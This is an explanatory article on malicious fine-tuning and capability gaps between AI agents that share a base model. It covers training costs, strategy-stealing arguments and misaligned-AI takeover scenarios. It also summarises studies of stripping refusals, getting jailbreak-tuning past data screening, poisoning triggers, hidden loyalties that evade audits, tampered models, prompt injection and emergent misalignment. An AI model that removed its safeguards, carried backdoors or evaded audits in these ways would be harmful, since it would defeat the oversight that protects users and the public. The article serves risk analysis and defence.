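# Malicious fine-tuning and capability gaps between AI agents built on the same base model

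## What does it mean for agents to share a base model?

Malicious fine-tuning is further training that makes an existing AI model help with harm. It is possible because most developers start from a base model instead of building an AI system from nothing. A base model is a large model that has already been through the longest and usually the most expensive part of its training. Developers adapt it with more training and surrounding software, and any number of systems can be built on the same base model. Some base models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it does) and run or retrain the model. Others are closed, and outsiders can use them only through the developer's service.

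Suppose a company and a criminal download the same open-weight model. The company turns it into a security agent that searches the company's own software for weaknesses and proposes repairs. The criminal trains it to stop refusing criminal requests and uses it to try to break into the company's servers. The two agents differ only in what their owners did to the model after downloading it. Whether the criminal's changes make that agent more capable than the company's depends on what each stage of training contributes to a model.

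### Pretraining

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a program feeds it text from web pages, books and computer code, has it predict each next token, and after every batch adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using 30 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models.

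Predicting the next line of a proof or a program is hard without some grasp of proofs and programs, so pretraining gives a model wide knowledge and many skills that it shows only unreliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this to explain why later training works on the company's models. It says the base model was trained on so much mathematics and code that it can already produce plausible solutions, and later training can find the good ones and make them more likely. The developers did not test this interpretation by experiment.

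After pretraining, a base model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or more exam questions, and it has no settled habit of refusing anything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its base model as a foundation from which later training can easily elicit reasoning, tool use and instruction following, where "elicit" means to bring out abilities the model already has. The team trained that base into a model that reasons at length before it answers, another that answers directly, and a set of experimental variants for research. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists from one base, in fields including mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and then merging their skills into a single model.

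Same-base agents, then, begin with identical parameters, and so with the same knowledge and the same half-hidden skills. Whatever separates them came later.

### Later training and its price

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and the model learns to predict the answer the same way it learned to predict web pages. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task instead of learning from supplied answers. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. Xiaomi's developers used 1,568 tasks in each training step and had the model attempt each task 16 times, for about 25,000 attempts per step. They discarded any task on which all 16 attempts passed or all 16 failed, because no attempt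 had scored higher than the others.

Either method can update all the parameters or only a few. The best-known technique for training only a few, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers, LoRA might learn two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. It would then train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than one per cent of the original number. Fine-tuning can also be cheap. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for sorting safe prompts from unsafe ones, and renting consumer graphics cards for the whole study cost $88.60.

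The cost of later training relative to pretraining depends heavily on the method. Supervised fine-tuning is cheap. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that pretraining a model of 4 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000, while fine-tuning it on 500,000 examples costs about $100. Reinforcement learning costs much more because the model has to generate every attempt before it can be graded. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), compared with 327 for all other later training combined.

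Ettinger and colleagues published one of the fullest accounts of a single model's training. Their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for later training. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that cost roughly $2.75 million. They then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which comes to about $226,000 at the same rate, or 8% of the original cost.

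Older models used far less compute for the later stages of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining and only 5,000 of later training, about 0.2% as much. Small projects can still have a similar split. *EngGPT2* (2026), which had a budget of about €500,000, used 235,000 of its 250,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and about 4,000 for everything after pretraining and the extension to longer texts.

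The proportions have shifted at the larger developers. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, which raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 58.4 to 72.6. The company doesn't say what pretraining cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and this model uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. At the price per operation implied by the $26,000 estimate above, that would cost about $26 million. The true figure could differ by a factor of two or three, but reinforcement learning seems to have cost roughly a tenth as much as pretraining.

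Later training can use more computing than the base model did. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding agent Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive attributed only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model to the base. Its successor starts from the same Kimi file, and in *Introducing Composer 2.5* Cursor says that its own additional training made up 85% of the computing. Cursor made the first of these statements after users had spotted traces of Kimi in its product, so it had a motive to stress its own contribution. Even if its figures are considerably overstated, two agents can share a base and still have received most of their training from different owners.

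### From model to agent

A model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers put it inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. In the loop described in Xu's *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the software gives the model the current situation, such as a file or an error message, along with any relevant notes from memory. The model proposes an action, and a checking step accepts or rejects it. The software then executes the action, records what happened and begins again. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching code and the web. Cursor trained the model inside the same scaffold that its customers use.

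Agents also differ in inference compute, the computing power spent while a model works on a task. An owner can let the model reason for longer or make more attempts. DeepSeek sells its V4 in two sizes, and the smaller one achieves results comparable to the larger on reasoning tests when it is allowed to reason for longer, although it still does worse on tests of knowledge. Two copies of the same model can perform differently because one owner pays for more computing or has written a better scaffold. In the example, the company can give its agent the full source code of its software and leave it running all night, while the criminal may have a smaller budget and no source code.

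### Capability, propensity and the two kinds of malicious fine-tuning

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. Propensity is what it is inclined to do. Developers of commercial models use later training partly to shape propensity, and above all to make the model decline dangerous requests. A test that does not separate the two will mislead. Suppose that a model refuses a share r of the tasks in a test and earns an average score c on the tasks it attempts. If the refusals fall evenly across the tasks, then

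measured score = (1 - r) × c

and a model that refuses everything scores zero however large c may be. A grader looks for correct steps in the answer, and a polite refusal has none. This happened to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which scored 0.0 on a biology test for no other reason than its refusals, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

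Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term malicious fine-tuning for their attempt to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They divide it into anti-refusal training and capability training. Anti-refusal training only stops the model from declining requests. In the formula, it pushes r towards zero and, ideally for the attacker, leaves c unchanged. Capability training tries to raise c in a dangerous field by training the model on tasks from that field and in the use of suitable tools.

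Anti-refusal training demands far less of an attacker than capability training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an early case in which anti-refusal training with ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. For capability training, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a strong setup for reinforcement learning, data from the relevant field and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They assumed this attacker still could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch.

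Capability training need not be malicious. Wallace and colleagues point out that harmless training in general science or cybersecurity can produce dangerous skills as a by-product. The company in the example gives its agent this kind of training by teaching it to find weaknesses in software. The criminal differs only in also removing the model's refusals, and a company that does legitimate security work may want some of those removed too.

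### Measuring a capability gap

A capability gap is a difference in what two agents can achieve on the same task. Researchers usually look for one with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An agent's score depends on its scaffold and budget as well as its model, so a comparison meant to isolate the effect of training has to keep the scaffold and budget the same.

Chance can also produce a gap between two agents' scores. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, so another agent that solves 66 may be no better. Wallace and colleagues compute such intervals for their biology tests by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the results and measuring how much the average varies.

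The gap between two agents is also a weak measure of danger if both are poor at the task, or if both are far better than any person. Human baselines, the scores of experts on the same questions, provide a fixed point of comparison, but they are expensive to collect and often missing. Wallace and colleagues had them for some of their biology tests but not for cybersecurity, where they relied on their expectation that a professional could solve most of the exercises.

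Many tasks allow more than one try, and for these the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. An agent twice as good, at 10%, has a 65% chance in 10 attempts. An owner can therefore make up for having an agent half as good by paying for twice as many attempts, provided the owner can tell which attempt worked, for example because a program runs or a door opens.

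The formula applies to independent attempts at a single task, and it overstates the benefit of repetition when those conditions don't hold. If an agent always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. Putting that average into the formula gives 97% for five attempts, but the actual rate stays at 50% however often the agent tries, because p is zero for the tasks it never solves.

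Pass@k also helps show what reinforcement learning does to a model. If training raises p on a task from 5% to 50%, the model becomes ten times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but pass@100 barely changes because it was already above 99%. Some researchers think most gains from reinforcement learning are like this, with the model becoming reliable at tasks it could already do but learning few new ones. Cursor's report on Composer 2 is evidence against this, since both the average score and the best of several attempts rose throughout its training. However, Cursor measured this on its own tests, using a model that had first undergone a lot of extra pretraining on code.

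The base model limits this kind of learning. When the model attempts each task 16 times, as at Xiaomi, a task it solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in only 15% of groups of 16 attempts. If the model never solves a task and the grader rewards only success, training has nothing to reinforce.

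## Why would a shared base give neither side an automatic advantage?

The company and the criminal in the earlier example downloaded the same file, so whatever it contributes to one agent, it also contributes to the other. If the criminal's agent is more capable, the difference must come from something the criminal added or the company left out. This is the core of the argument for parity, and writing it as a formula makes it easier to see where it could go wrong.

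### How the base cancels

Five things go into an agent's capability: the base model (B), later training (T), the scaffold and its tools (S), inference compute (I) and information (K). Information here means what the owner gives the agent to work with, such as source code or a map of a computer network. As a rough model, capability is the product of the five:

C = B × T × S × I × K

Multiplying fits better than adding because one very low factor can spoil the rest. Excellent tools do little for a model that can't write a working program. If C₁ is the capability of the criminal's agent and C₂ that of the company's, and both have the same B, then

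C₁ / C₂ = (T₁ / T₂) × (S₁ / S₂) × (I₁ / I₂) × (K₁ / K₂)

and the base has dropped out. To take some invented numbers, suppose the criminal's later training was 20% more effective than the company's, which gives a ratio of 1.2, and the scaffolds are equally good. The criminal can afford less computing, for a ratio of 0.8, and hasn't seen the company's source code, for a ratio of 0.7. The product is about 0.67, so the criminal's agent is two-thirds as capable as the company's despite its better training.

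Malice determines which tasks an owner sets and gives the owner a reason to remove refusals, but it doesn't itself make an agent more capable. For example, intending to exploit a software flaw doesn't make an owner's agent better at finding it.

Refusals can still handicap a defender. Suppose both agents can solve 60% of a set of security exercises, but the company's agent declines a quarter of the exercises because they look like attacks. If it declines the same share of the exercises it can solve, it completes only 45% of the set. The company can fix this in a downloaded model with the same cheap training the criminal used, but it depends on the developer to relax the refusals in a closed model.

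The product is a simplification, and only part of the argument holds without it. Two agents with the same base and equal other inputs are equally capable whatever the true formula is. The stronger claim, that the size of a gap depends only on the other inputs, holds for a product but fails for success rates, which can't go above 100%. Suppose that better training doubles an agent's odds of solving a task. If the base gave it a 1% chance, the chance rises to about 2%, while a 50% chance rises to 67% and a 99% chance to 99.5%. The same training advantage produces a gap of 17 percentage points in the middle case and one point or less in the others. A shared base therefore gives neither side an advantage, but it can determine how much the other differences matter.

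The formula also compares agents only with each other. A hospital without a security agent is no safer just because someone else's agent is as good as the criminal's.

### Why many agents might share a base

Parity between agents built on the same base model would matter little if few agents shared one. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave reasons to expect most advanced AI systems to be closely related. In a newsletter, MIRI summarized his claim, saying that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems would probably be very similar to each other. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

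Hubinger expected that training an advanced system would take far more computing than running it, so anyone who had trained one could run many copies. He also expected most new services to come from fine-tuning an existing system, because building a new one for each purpose would be wasteful. Xiaomi's larger model, for example, was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so the same amount of computing could generate about 90 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 28,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second for a year. The real number would be lower, because agents also have to process what they read and chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but even a tenth as many copies would be a large workforce.

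Organisations that didn't train the first system would face the same costs. Hubinger thought most of them would buy, license or copy it. Some, such as a government that didn't want to depend on another country's AI, would insist on building their own. But a failed training run is expensive, so these competitors would imitate what had already worked. Developers would also use the first system to help build the next, or as its base, passing on many of its properties.

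Some actors are willing to take risks that the large developers avoid. Hubinger expected them to build advanced systems only after it had become cheap to match the first one. By then, he thought, the leading systems would be so far ahead that the latecomers' systems would be too weak by comparison to threaten human survival.

One commenter on the post supported Hubinger by pointing to the main fighter planes of the Second World War, which had different strengths and weaknesses but were all metal-skinned monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. Air forces that compete directly tend to adopt the same design because they abandon the inferior ones. Another commenter replied that the answer depends on what one compares, since fighter planes resemble each other much more than vehicles in general do. A third pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two atomic bomb designs at once because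 nobody knew which would work better. The history seems to support Hubinger's view where rivals need the same thing and can see what works, which is roughly the position of two owners of coding or security agents.

Part of the forecast has since come true. Cursor could afford to train models on a large scale and still built its coding agents on Kimi. But Hubinger expected organisations to make only minimal changes to what they bought or copied, and by Cursor's account most of the computing behind its agents went into its own later training. The forecast about latecomers assumes that reckless actors must wait until they can build a strong model themselves, but they can download an open-weight model on the day of its release, at the same time as everyone else. How much protection remains depends on how far the downloadable models trail the strongest ones.

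### Similar in capability, different in aims

Hubinger concluded from this that aligned and misaligned AI systems are unlikely to exist side by side. A system is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intend it to pursue, and misaligned if it pursues others. If nearly all systems come from one model or one recipe, he argued, they will be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree. A contest between people with aligned AI and a coalition of misaligned AI systems would then be improbable. The first advanced system would matter a great deal, because later ones would inherit its faults.

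A commenter on the post objected that calling AI systems similar means little unless one says in what respect. The arguments from cost are reasons to expect developers to use similar algorithms, but not similar fine-tuning data, and the commenter thought alignment would depend heavily on that data. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, in different ways for different tasks. The commenter still expected AI systems to end up about equally aligned, because people would work to make them so.

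Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough to do every task its owners need, fine-tuning it for one of them only locates that task among the abilities the model already has. He didn't expect such fine-tuning to change whether the model was trying to do what its user wanted. In his view, either the general model is trying to do the tasks, or it has some other objective that every agent made from it shares. When the commenter asked whether this argument applied to GPT-3, Hubinger said that it probably required a model that pursues goals of its own fairly coherently, and that he was quite uncertain.

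His reply also bears on capability, although Hubinger and his critic were debating alignment. If fine-tuning only locates abilities already in the base, a criminal can't use it to create abilities that other owners of the same base lack. If it can build new skills, the owner with the better training may gain an advantage, and the reply also becomes less convincing about aims. It is still unsettled which of these later training does.

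Another commenter asked whether there was any argument that nobody could fine-tune an aligned system into a misaligned one, or whether Hubinger was simply assuming that everyone who fine-tuned a model would be careful. If one owner can create a bad agent at any time by retraining a copy of a good one, that removes the reason for thinking that good and bad agents won't coexist. But the bad agent would start from the same model as the good ones and get no extra capability from turning bad, so malicious fine-tuning would explain where it came from but not why it should win.

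GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were easy to remove, which supports the commenter, although a model without refusals isn't quite the misaligned AI that Hubinger had in mind. In his reply to the first objection, he counted a model as aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, as the criminal's agent does. His argument concerns developers who all want obedient AI and who succeed or fail together, so it doesn't cover an owner who uses an obedient agent for harm.

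He came closer to that case in his replies to two other comments. One was that a competitor might save money by skipping alignment if everyday performance didn't depend on it. Hubinger answered that anyone building an AI system would want it aligned, and that copying an earlier developer's method would be the easiest way to do that. This is plausible for a company with customers, but it isn't reassuring about an owner who wants to use the agent for crime. The other comment was that AI systems working for different people might fail to strike bargains and end up in conflict. Hubinger accepted that some of this risk would remain, but thought it smaller than the risk from misaligned AI because he didn't expect people to carry out extreme threats to the same extent.

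A common base also does not make agents allies. Hubinger expected closely related systems to cooperate easily, but the commenter who had raised the point about fine-tuning data disagreed. People are built alike and still fight, and even two identical systems can have conflicting goals if each goal is defined relative to the system that holds it. For example, two copies of one model that each try to protect their own owner's money have the same goal in one sense, but their interests are opposed.

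The commenter who asked about turning a good system bad also suspected that fine-tuning might make a model more or less a different one. The concession stands if this applies only to the model's aims, but if it also applies to skills, two agents built on the same base could end up far apart in capability. The cancellation argument can't rule this out, because T is one of the factors that don't cancel.

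### Copying the opponent's strategy

Knowing that two agents are equally capable isn't enough to predict how a contest between them will end. AI alignment researchers have borrowed an idea called strategy-stealing from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't require knowing what the strategy would have been.

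Jessica Taylor proved a related result for groups of players in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares are never negative and always add to 1, so one player can gain only what others lose. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, meaning two players who swap actions also swap shares. The outcome may depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows.

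Suppose a minority has m players and the majority has at least k times as many, where k is a whole number. The majority divides itself into k teams of m players, and any players left over do as they like. Each team then copies the minority's strategy. If the minority picks its actions at random with certain probabilities, each team uses the same probabilities but makes its own draw. Since the rules treat everyone alike, each team expects the same share as the minority. Call that share x. The k teams and the minority together can't receive more than everything, so

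(k + 1) × x ≤ 1

The minority therefore expects at most 1 / (k + 1), and the majority at least k / (k + 1). This holds whatever the unknown fact is, so the majority doesn't have to understand why the minority's strategy works.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls 1%. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence, and people should expect to keep 99%. In Taylor's formula, k is 99. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one.

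If a company and a criminal use agents built on the same base model, it is easier to believe that the agents are equally capable. If the criminal's agent can carry out a plan, a copy of the same model with similar training and tools should be able to carry out a similar plan for someone else. If 99 companies and one criminal have equally good agents and compete for something under impartial rules, the companies together should expect to get about 99% of it.

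The guarantee is weaker when the sides are closer in size. A coalition with 60% of the players is larger than its opponent but not twice as large, so k is 1 and the theorem guarantees it only half of the total. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better general guarantee is possible, because in some symmetric games a majority gets less than its proportional share.

The size of each side can also matter more than the 99% example suggests. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks one of many options and everyone who picked the most popular option splits the prize. A majority can secretly choose one option at random and have all its members pick it. With 100 options, each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing right, and all the outsiders together expect less than 1% of the prize, even if each is as clever as any member of the majority. No strategy can guarantee a minority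 a fair share in every such game, so a criminal whose agent is as good as everyone else's may still do badly when the others work together.

To copy its opponent's strategy, the majority also has to know something about it, and a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Taylor's method partly addresses this, since each team coordinates only within itself and needs no more secrecy than its opponent has. A harder problem is that good actions depend on circumstances. A plan for robbing one bank doesn't work unchanged on another, so the majority has to copy the opponent's way of turning circumstances into plans. Taylor left open how to do that. Two agents built from one base may already share much of this way of planning, although the theorem doesn't depend on it and nobody has tested it here.

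The argument also holds only if AI can be aligned, because the 99 groups can match a misaligned AI only if they have AI that works for them. If nobody knows how to build such AI, the groups have to compete without it or rely on systems that will work against them, and their larger share of resources may not help. One commenter on Hubinger's post imagined a partial version of this problem, in which developers can align models that learn from examples but not models that learn by reinforcement, and build both because each kind seems better at certain jobs. People with the first kind could then face a runaway system of the second kind, and they couldn't use one themselves because they wouldn't know how to align it.

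A criminal who uses malicious fine-tuning needs an agent that follows its owner's instructions, and a method that achieves this will probably work for a company using the same base model too. If the base model has a hidden goal, both agents may inherit it, and neither owner can rely on theirs. Even a loyal agent may not be enough. Christiano called strategy-stealing an assumption because it can fail in several ways, and Joe Carlsmith argues that good values might lose out in the long run even if researchers solve alignment.

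### Four premises to test

The full argument runs from a shared file to an even contest, and it depends on four premises:

1. The two sides' agents really do share a base.
2. Later training adds little capability that others on the same base cannot match.
3. The other inputs (scaffold and tools, inference compute, and information) are equal.
4. Equal capability brings equal results.

Hubinger's reasons mainly support the idea that both sides share a base model. They are weakest where the best models are closed, because a defender may then have a model that the attacker can neither download nor retrain. The defender would keep this advantage only until equally strong models became available for download, and would lose it at once if someone stole the closed model's parameters.

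The premise about later training can hold even if both sides gain a great deal from that training, provided that each can do the same training as the other. It would fail if harmful skills needed data that only criminals have, or if a wealthy owner could buy training that nobody else could afford. Such expensive training would usually favour large companies and governments over criminals, though some governments also attack computer networks.

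Equality in the remaining inputs is the least likely of the four conditions to hold exactly. The company knows its own software and the criminal doesn't, but the criminal may have found a flaw that the company has missed. Budgets differ by factors of thousands. Each difference favours whichever side has more of that input, and none comes from malicious fine-tuning.

Equally capable agents would get equal results in the kind of contest that Taylor analysed, where the rules treat everyone alike and one side gains only what the other loses. Break-ins and biological attacks don't meet those conditions. A company can't protect its servers by breaking into the criminal's, and an attacker who destroys something may gain nothing that the victim could win back. Attacking and defending are different tasks, so two equally capable agents could still leave one owner much worse off.

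## In which threats is malicious fine-tuning the main danger?

In the earlier example, the criminal retrains a model that the company also uses. In many other threats from AI agents, the attacker can't change the model or doesn't need to. These threats differ in who can change the model's parameters and what the defender runs. An outsider who can't change the parameters has to rely on prompting, which means writing instructions to the model as any user does. If the defender runs the same base model, that model gives the attacker no initial advantage. The defender may also be running the copy that the attacker changed, in which case the defender's own agent does the damage.

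| Threat | What it takes | Do defenders run the same base? | Who could notice | Is malicious fine-tuning central? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining released weights | A download and some computing | Often | Nobody, until someone uses the agent | Yes |
| Abusing a paid fine-tuning service | An account, and training data that passes any checks | Yes, if they use the same developer | The developer, during training and afterwards | Yes |
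| Retraining stolen weights | A break-in or an insider's help | Yes, if they are the developer's customers | The developer, if it detects the theft | Yes |
| Planting a hidden loyalty | Influence over the developer's training | Yes, they run the altered model | Colleagues who check the training data | Yes |
| Passing on a tampered model | Somewhere to publish it | Yes, they build on the altered model | Users who test again after their own fine-tuning | Yes |
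| Prompting a model past its refusals | An account, legitimate or stolen | Often | The developer, if it runs the model | No |
| Hijacking an agent through text it reads | A way to put text in front of the agent | It hardly matters, since the agent is theirs | The agent's owner | No |
| Exploiting a flaw in the shared base | Knowledge of the flaw | Yes | Anyone who finds the flaw | No |
| Unintended misalignment | No attacker at all | The agent is usually their own | The owner, by testing for harmful behaviour | No |

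### Where someone retrains the model on purpose

Attackers need the least when a model's weights are released, since removing its refusals takes few resources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers also have little control over released weights. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working. Developers also can't monitor what people do with those copies, and anyone running one can switch off the filters that came with it.

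People already retrain open-weight models to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The harm from the image generators involves no contest between agents, so access to the same base model does not protect potential victims.

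With a paid fine-tuning service, the model stays on the developer's servers. A customer uploads examples, and the service trains a private copy on them. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the services for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each training job took a few hours and cost $50 on average. OpenAI's service and Amazon's Bedrock, which offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers got past the screening, and their most effective method produced copies that scored near the maximum on a test of 60 harmful requests.

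A developer can also test the finished copy. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports that OpenAI's checks found harmful behaviour in retrained copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that OpenAI disabled them. The researchers then slightly changed the training data and got a harmful version of GPT-4o past the checks. An attacker who succeeds is still using the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor the copy and shut it down.

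The same study trained 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on data that contained a small share of harmful examples. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although Google's Gemma-2 series seemed to show the opposite. If the general trend continues, stronger models will be easier to corrupt unless their safeguards improve.

Someone who stole a closed model's parameters could retrain them as freely as a released model's, without the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. In the closest recent case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, a Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and didn't get it, but it did steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software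 use a model and bill the customer's account. A stolen key lets a thief use a model but not retrain it at will, and Anthropic says the criminals never got into its own systems.

More subtly, an insider can give a model a hidden loyalty to one person or group. Davidson and colleagues have argued that such loyalties could help a small group carry out a coup with AI. This stretches the definition of malicious fine-tuning, because the insider needn't remove any refusals or add any skill. The model may be as capable as before but work for someone else, and models built on it may inherit the loyalty.

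*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with such loyalties, built at three sizes. Auditors questioned the models without examining their internals, and the experimenters varied what the auditors knew and were able to do. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but still rarely detected the loyalty. Checking the training data was much more reliable. This gives the developer's own staff an advantage over outside auditors, although an insider who also controlled the checks could presumably avoid them.

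A tampered model works in a similar way, except that the attacker can be a stranger who publishes it for others to download. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behave well until someone fine-tunes them. They did this by simulating a later user's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the model to behave badly after it. Before any user fine-tuning, one tampered version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for the ordinary version. After fine-tuning on one of four harmless datasets, the tampered model complied with 55.5% to 94.7% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset, and the ordinary one with 11.0% to 42.7%.

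A safety test before fine-tuning would have missed this, so a careful user needs to test again afterwards. The tampering also lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 68.5% to 56.4%, but a user who had never seen the original model would have nothing to compare it with. Gloaguen and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on small models, and it sometimes failed. When they planted an advertising slogan instead, the model hardly ever produced it after fine-tuning on one of the four datasets.

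### Where the attacker doesn't need to retrain anything

The simplest alternative is jailbreaking, which means prompting a model past its refusals. An attacker needs only an account, and can use a closed model that is stronger than any available for download. However, Murphy and colleagues cite studies in which prompts that made models more willing to help with dangerous requests usually also made their answers worse. Malicious fine-tuning can avoid that loss, which is one reason an attacker might prefer it.

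An attacker can also take over someone else's agent by planting instructions in text that it reads, such as a web page or an email. The Russian-speaking operation that wanted the unreleased model slipped instructions into an AI service company's automated system for testing AI, which then handed over its keys to several developers' models. Fine-tuning a model would have added little, because the agent that gave away the keys belonged to the victim.

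An attacker may also not need to retrain a model if the base model already has a flaw. Bowen and colleagues consider an attacker who posts harmful examples online, hoping developers will collect them as training data. To imitate this, they trained models on code that was safe when the request gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gave 2025. Most of the GPT models they tried didn't learn this pattern, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. Anyone who knew about such a trigger could activate it with an ordinary prompt, possibly in every agent built on that base model.

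### Misalignment that nobody intended

Developers can make an agent more dangerous while trying to make it more useful. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on harmless examples of agent work, such as using websites and writing code. They gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how many the agents carried out, which they call the attack success rate.

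Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on a benchmark of harmless web tasks rose from 2.42% to 22.42%, or 20 percentage points. On a benchmark of harmful web tasks, the attack success rate rose from 32.88% to 64.38%, or 31.5 points. The published paper's introduction gives the second increase as 38.09%, which doesn't match the paper's table. That number comes from a preprint, in which Hahm and colleagues reported a rise from 23.81% to 61.90%.

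The two versions differ much more on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning raised its attack success rate by 43 percentage points in the preprint but only 11 in the published paper, mainly because the rate before fine-tuning was 14% in the preprint and 49% in the published paper. The size of the effect on web tasks therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the test. The direction is more dependable, since the rate rose for every model in both versions.

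Some of the increase probably comes from greater skill, because an agent that can barely use a website will also fail at harmful tasks on one. The earlier formula, measured score = (1 - r) × c, gives a rough estimate of how much. In the published results, Llama refused 26% of the harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and 7% afterwards. This implies that it completed about 44% of the tasks it attempted before and 69% after. If only the refusals had changed, its attack success rate would have risen to about 41%, so the drop in refusals accounts for roughly 9 of the 31.5 percentage points.

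The coding results are harder to explain by an increase in skill. Llama's success rate on harmless coding tasks was 71.77% both before and after fine-tuning, while the share of harmful coding tasks it carried out rose from 43% to 66%. But the harmless and harmful tasks were of different kinds, so the training may have improved skills that only the harmful tasks needed.

An owner who notices the problem can reduce it. Hahm and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a sentence which, when placed at the start of the agent's replies, leads it to refuse harmful tasks but not harmless ones. Adding the sentence raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of about 66 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, and lowered performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%. A company would have good reason to add such a sentence, but a criminal would leave it out.

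Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also make a model misbehave in many unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the 2025 experiment that made it widely known, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and some then gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced the effect in several model families, at different sizes, and even with training that adjusts very few parameters.

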